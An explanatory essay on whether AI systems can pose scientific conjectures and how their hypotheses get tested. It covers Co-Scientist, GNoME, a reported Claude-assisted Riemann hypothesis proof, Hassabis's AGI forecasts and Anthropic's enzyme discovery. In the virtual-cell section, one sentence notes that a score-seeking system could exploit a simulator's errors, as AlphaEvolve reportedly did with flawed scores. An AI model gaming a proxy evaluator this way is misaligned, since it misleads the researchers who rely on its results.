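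Three papers from August 2026 reply to Zahavy. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, agree that language models can't make the jump but reject his explanation. Their counterexample is Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy at high frequencies. In 1900 Planck avoided this result by assuming that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. He didn't have to imagine falling or touching anything. Balani and Panda conclude that the penalty for keeping a wrong theory forces a jump, and that a language model with fixed weights faces no such penalty.

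Planck is a good counterexample to the need for a body, but he is weaker support for Balani and Panda's own theory. He first found his radiation formula in October 1900 by fitting it to new measurements, and only then looked for assumptions that would justify it. That sounds much like induction followed by a search for premises. Balani and Panda also cite results in which models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as tasks got harder, while the spread of probabilities over their possible outputs hardly changed. These results show that the models didn't become less sure as they became less accurate, but not that they would need to incur a physical penalty to improve.

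Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, makes a narrower claim about one kind of abduction, recognising that two separately developed structures are the same. In his example, a model received a diagram from work on gravitational memory, the lasting displacement that a gravitational wave leaves behind. The model proposed that the central equations were equivalent to those astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of distant galaxies, and then verified the equivalence. Different fields often draw the same structure the same way even when they share no useful vocabulary, so a diagram can reveal a connection that a word search would miss.

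Farmer points out that one real case is enough to refute a claim of "never", and he claims no more than that. In this case, somebody chose the diagram, and both sets of equations already existed. Farmer proposes a benchmark with blinded runs and deliberate decoys to find out how often models can do this, but he hasn't run it.

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, did run a test. They asked whether a model can abandon the answer that comes naturally to it when that answer is wrong. In their simplest puzzle, a hidden set contains one marked object, and the model has to say what else is in it. The default answer is that there is nothing else. The researchers then add some conditions:

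- There is an operation that moves at least one object in the set.
- The operation leaves the marked object where it is.
- Doing the operation twice puts everything back.
- The set has at most three objects.

One object must move, and it must swap places with another, because otherwise a second operation wouldn't restore it. Neither can be the marked object, so the set has exactly three objects, two of which the model had to invent.

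Shi and colleagues tested 14 models on 259 puzzles from three families. When given the conditions, the models returned the default answer only once in 13,300 attempts. On one family, three of the commercial models solved 159 of 162 trials with the conditions, but gave the default answer in 106 of 108 without them. This is good evidence that language models can depart from the obvious pattern. But the researchers acknowledge that they supplied the conditions and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to find the conditions himself. A computer could also check the models' answers.

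Balani and Panda also discuss an objection from Luciano Floridi and colleagues. Models learn from text that already contains scientists' explanations, so a model that produces a good hypothesis may be recombining old ones. This makes all such evidence harder to interpret, and it is a strong reason to want something like the Einstein test, despite its problems.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, Hassabis's own example of a great conjecture. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof checkers. Alpöge also proved a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

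The hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer, but irregularly, as numbers get larger. Bernhard Riemann found that a function now called the zeta function controls the irregularities. He proposed that all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If he was right, the number of primes below any limit stays very close to a smooth estimate.

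Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. Claude and Alpöge therefore started with a question that mathematicians had considered important for more than 160 years, in a form precise enough for Lean to check. In July 2025, Hassabis said that AI might eventually solve a problem of this class and still be unable to pose one. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' Move 37 moment. On Hassabis's scale, a brilliant move in an existing game, such as Move 37, ranks below inventing a game.

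Solving problems and posing them aren't completely separate, though. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by proving much of a later conjecture linking two distant areas of mathematics. Other mathematicians had proposed the conjecture and noticed that it would settle Fermat's problem. Anyone who proves a hard theorem has to guess which intermediate statements are true and worth proving, and sometimes has to define new concepts to state them. A proof of 17 million lines presumably required many such guesses.

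An intermediate statement can be tested by whether it helps to prove the theorem, but Riemann had no such target when he wrote down his hypothesis. If mathematicians start using concepts from the new proof on unrelated problems, that would be real evidence that a machine can come up with ideas worth studying. Finding out will take time. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* calls the proof unreadable to humans, and a full-time reader spending ten seconds on each line would need more than 20 years. It also matters which ideas came from Claude and which came from Alpöge. According to Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Alpöge said only that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude".

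Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, expects the methods to work on anything that people can definitely test. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as including AI research in that category.

AI research partly meets that condition, since a researcher can measure whether a new training method works. But Hassabis doubted that AI could think of a new design like the Transformer, and measurement helps only after somebody has proposed a design.

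### A shorter forecast with the same gap

Newspapers in October 2026 reported that Hassabis had brought his forecast for AGI forward again. He had told CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* in April 2025 that it was five to ten years away, and he now said two to three. But he had given a shorter forecast before that one:

| Date | Source | Forecast | Implied years |
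|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Kantrowitz | Probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| April 2025 | CBS News | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| July 2025 | Lex Fridman Podcast | 50% chance by 2030 | 2030 as the midpoint |
| January 2026 | Davos | 50% chance by the end of the decade | About 2030 as the midpoint |
| May 2026 | McDowell | About 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Kanchwala | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

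The forecast has moved a long way since April 2025, but the expected date is almost the same as it was in January 2025, and the wait is shorter mostly because time has passed. He does seem less confident about the date, since a 50% chance by 2030 leaves plenty of room for a later one.

InternetUA reports that in the October interview Hassabis still expected AGI to differ from today's models in its consistency and original ideas, and still offered the Einstein test as a criterion. He can hold both views if he expects somebody to supply what is missing very soon. In July 2025 he said there was about an even chance that scaling up existing methods would be enough, and that roughly half of the lab's resources were going into new ideas in case it wasn't.

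The new forecast is harder to reconcile with what he told Manyika earlier in 2026, that human experts would supply the conjectures for the next decade or so. By his definition, AGI must be able to come up with a good conjecture. If AGI arrives by 2029, humans will no longer be the only source of good conjectures, several years earlier than he said. He gave the October interview a month before the Riemann proof, so it can't show whether that result changed his mind.

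## What replaces the evaluator when the answer lies in a laboratory?

A system that produced excellent conjectures would still have to find out which were true. Hassabis discussed this with the YouTube channel Two Minute Papers while he was still chief executive. According to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki, he said that self-improving systems work in coding and mathematics because checking is fast and cheap and a system can generate its own training data. In physics, chemistry and biology, someone has to run an experiment "in the world of atoms", so each round takes far longer. He wondered whether science is now short of hypotheses or of validation, the testing of hypotheses against the world.

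He said his own lab had about 200,000 designs for new materials, some of them possible superconductors, and no fast way to test them. A laboratory that made and measured ten a day would need about 55 years to get through them all.

### GNoME and the crystals nobody had made

One way to avoid the wait is to search with a proxy evaluator. DeepMind did this with GNoME, a system for finding new crystals, which it announced in November 2023. GNoME altered known crystals, for example by swapping one element for another. A neural network predicted the energy of each candidate, a slower physics calculation checked the promising ones, and the network trained on those calculations before the next round. A crystal counted as stable if the same atoms couldn't reach a lower energy as a mixture of other known compounds. DeepMind reported 2.2 million new crystals and singled out about 380,000 as the most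 stable.

The physics calculation is for a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. It doesn't determine whether a chemist could make the crystal or whether anyone would have a use for it.

A robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making around 40 new materials with GNoME's help. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, analysed the results in 2024 and concluded that none of them was new, according to *New Scientist*'s *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* (2025). A common problem was disorder. A calculation might predict a new crystal in which iron and manganese atoms alternate neatly, but in a real furnace the two kinds of atom may swap places at random, producing a compound chemists already know.

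Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined GNoME's own list that year. They found little evidence of compounds that were all three of new, credible and useful, and thousands of the entries contained scarce radioactive elements. Kohli nevertheless presented GNoME in 2026 as "charting new universes of stable materials". That description is fair if "stable" means calculated to be stable. Someone looking for a battery material would rather start from 380,000 candidates than from every possible combination, but would still have to make and test them.

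### How Co-Scientist replaces a test with a debate

Materials scientists can at least compute an energy, but a biologist who wants to know how a disease spreads has no such number. Google's Co-Scientist produces one by holding a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which Hassabis and Kohli co-authored, describes the system.

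A scientist types in a research goal. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses. Another reviews them as a journal referee would, breaking each one into its assumptions and looking for evidence against them. A ranking agent then runs a tournament, pairing off the hypotheses and staging a debate over which one in each pair is more novel, more likely to be correct and easier to test. An evolution agent combines and reworks the winners, and the results go back into the tournament. The system summarises recurring faults and adds the summary to the agents' prompts for the next round, without retraining Gemini, the model behind all the agents.

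Every hypothesis starts at 1,200 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. The winner of a debate gains points and the loser loses them, with larger changes after an upset. Under the standard chess formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 76%.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) traces the idea of having hypotheses compete in debates to game-playing systems such as AlphaGo. The rules of Go determine who won a game, but a Gemini model picks the winner of a debate, and the hypothesis it rates as more convincing can be false.

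This makes the Elo rating another proxy evaluator. Across 203 research goals, the best hypotheses gained points the longer the system ran, but the same kind of model wrote and judged them. Gottweis and colleagues also asked human experts to rank Co-Scientist against three ordinary language models on 11 goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The experts preferred Co-Scientist, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking, and the researchers say the study was too small for reliable conclusions.

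The researchers also tested some of the hypotheses in the laboratory. Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists picked five drugs from its 30 top-ranked proposals, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. In a harder test, the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier evidence of working against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, worked. In one line of leukaemia cells, it reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar, against 180 nanomolar in the non-leukaemia cells used for comparison. In two of the other three leukaemia lines, it took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough for those would have affected the comparison cells first.

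### Penadés's unpublished answer

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. One family, the cf-PICIs, makes its own shells, much like those of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage also needs a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of phage infects only a narrow range of bacteria, yet cf-PICIs turn up in many species. Penadés's team found that the shells use tails from phages that infect unrelated species, which the team calls "tail piracy" (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025).

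Confirming a hypothesis from an AI system can take decades, as Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*. They avoided the wait by asking a question that Penadés's team had already answered but not yet published. Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist in 2024. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked the team's own hypothesis first, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). He was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

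But the team's earlier papers had already revealed much of the answer. Fillol-Salom, Martínez-Rubio and colleagues (2018) showed in *Phage-inducible chromosomal islands are ubiquitous within the bacterial universe* that the wider family of elements is common and travels in phage-like particles. A 2023 paper, which Co-Scientist had as input, described how these elements take phage tails. The researchers then thought an element could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up free tails outside the cell.

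So Co-Scientist had to find one step, and *New Scientist* suggests it may have done so by overlooking the apparent limitation that had held the team back. Penadés said that "everything was already published, but in different bits". Still, none of the other AI systems he tried found the answer, and some failed even when given the paper that described it. This is good evidence that Co-Scientist can combine published findings in a way that experts had missed, but much weaker evidence that it can come up with an idea far from anything in the literature.

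The team had spent years proving the hypothesis as well as thinking of it, so Co-Scientist did not do a decade's work in two days. Without the team's experiments, nobody would have known that the first explanation on the list was better than the fourth.

### Three targets against two

Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, used Co-Scientist to study liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. His team asked it about epigenomic changes, which affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. According to PsyPost, the team says it gave the system a single prompt. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein, and Peltz chose two others from the literature.

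The team grew tiny pieces of liver tissue from human stem cells, added a signal that causes scarring, and tracked a fluorescent marker in the cells that make collagen. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) report that drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced the scarring without harming the cells. The drug against the third target didn't work and was toxic, and neither of Peltz's choices worked.

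Five targets are too few to show who chooses better. If exactly two of the five were going to work, three picked at random would include both 30% of the time. Co-Scientist also had help from experts, who, according to Gottweis and colleagues, selected its three from its top-ranked hypotheses.

The novelty is disputed too. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that the drugs were all well established as treatments for scarring and that there was "nothing new here". Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) counters that only a handful of papers had linked one of them to liver fibrosis. The lab also reports that the best of the drugs, vorinostat, blocked 91% of a "damage response". In the original study, this figure refers to changes in how the cells package their DNA, not to scarring.

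Peltz has two leads worth following. The liver tissue he used is itself a proxy for a patient, and Guan and colleagues note that many fibrosis drugs looked promising before clinical trials but failed in them.

### Cheap ideas and slow tests

*Conjecture Machines*, published in July 2026, draws on interviews with ten of DeepMind's researchers and engineers. Its title comes from Karl Popper, the philosopher who described science as conjectures and refutations. Google DeepMind argues that agents have made conjectures plentiful and fairly cheap, while refutations remain slow and expensive, and that the gap is widening in most disciplines.

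Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and one in 20 is right. On average, it finds a correct one every two months. If an agent raises the supply of hypotheses from 50 to 5,000, that rate stays the same because the laboratory still tests only ten a month. If the agent can also rank them well enough that one in five of those tested is right, the laboratory finds two a month on average.

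Good ranking requires reliable confidence estimates. AlphaFold gives one with each prediction, but nobody has worked out how to produce them reliably for open-ended reasoning. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads Co-Scientist, says that one hallucinated claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole proposal, and it may take a specialist to notice the error.

An agent tuned to avoid errors also tends to stay close to what people already know, and tuning it for originality makes it wrong more often. For example, a careful referee in 1915 who knew the geological literature would probably have ranked continental drift low.

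Google DeepMind acknowledges that most scientists have no shortage of ideas, and that many already struggle to get enough time in facilities to run their experiments. If agents lengthen the queue of untested hypotheses, that isn't necessarily a loss, since many of them may not deserve a test.

### Faster laboratories

The obvious remedy is to test faster. In the Two Minute Papers interview, Hassabis said that DeepMind was building an automated materials laboratory in London and that he expected automated biology laboratories in about 18 to 24 months if robotics progressed. DeepMind also has a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, and pays independent scientists to test hypotheses they developed with agents. *Scientific slop* (2026) describes Robin, a system from the AI research organisation FutureHouse that feeds experimental results back into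 its agents' reasoning.

However, robots don't make cells grow faster. Google DeepMind concedes that automated laboratories suit only some fields, are expensive and are at an early stage. These laboratories also have to interpret their own measurements. The robots in Berkeley did make materials, but those materials were wrongly identified as new.

Outside laboratories can already test narrow questions quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude had designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of its designs bound, compared with a typical 10% to 15%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, which still takes weeks. A single measurement can show whether a protein binds to its target,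 but whether it would make a good drug depends on much else.

Clinical trials are even slower. Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug company, is building another half-dozen to a dozen models that he compares to AlphaFold, and he thinks AI could shorten trials by helping to choose patients and doses. In January 2025 he hoped to have the company's first drugs in human trials by the end of that year, but in January 2026 he put the date at the end of 2026.

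### Simulated cells and rewards from the world

Hassabis's virtual cell would move most of the testing into a computer. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025, he suggested it might speed up experiments 100-fold.

Hassabis's 100-fold saving is plausible, but the laboratory would still have many compounds to test. Suppose one compound in 10,000 works against a disease, and the simulator is right about 99% of the compounds that work and 99% of those that don't. Out of a million compounds, it would pass 99 of the 100 that work, along with about 10,000 that don't. The laboratory would then test roughly 100 compounds for each success instead of 10,000, and about 99% of those it tested would fail. A system that searched for high scores could do worse, since it might exploit the simulator's errors, as AlphaEvolve did with flawed scores.

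David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed a different solution in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which is to have systems learn from rewards measured in the world. They argue that if a person scores ideas before anyone has tried them, the system can't discover any idea whose value the person fails to see. An agent trying to reduce global warming could instead learn from measured levels of carbon dioxide. Silver was at DeepMind when he wrote this and left in early 2026 to found the company Ineffable Intelligence.

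The argument also applies to Co-Scientist's debates, where a model does the scoring in advance. But reinforcement learning needs many rewards. AlphaZero learned chess from about 40 million games against itself, and a laboratory running 1,000 experiments a day would need more than a century to produce that many results. Silver and Sutton themselves suggest taking the measurements from a simulator when the goal is a stronger material. This would be much faster but would bring back the problem of the proxy.

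### Anthropic's 950 agents

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

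One agent had noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside an enzyme's gene in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind the best-known gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists then found that the repeats produce distinct short RNA molecules during an infection. This suggests that the repeats have a function, but nobody knows what it is, and there is no evidence that the system edits genes.

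The agents had no evaluator to identify which of the 200,000 enzymes were interesting. The result is therefore relevant to Hassabis's doubts about whether AI has scientific taste, but it's unclear how much of the taste was Claude's. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told reporters that an agent had taken a broad direction and used its own judgement about what mattered. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them, and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

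Mario Rodríguez Mestre says he had already described the same patterns in unpublished doctoral work at the University of Copenhagen, and had kept drafts in a private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't show that it did, but he suspects that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Recul notes that outsiders can't yet compare the two bodies of work. If Mestre is right about the patterns and Claude found them independently, the case resembles Penadés's, in which an AI system quickly found something experts knew but hadn't published.

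Researchers still have to find out what the repeats do. Biologists first noticed CRISPR's own repeats in 1987 but didn't turn the system into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place until 2012.
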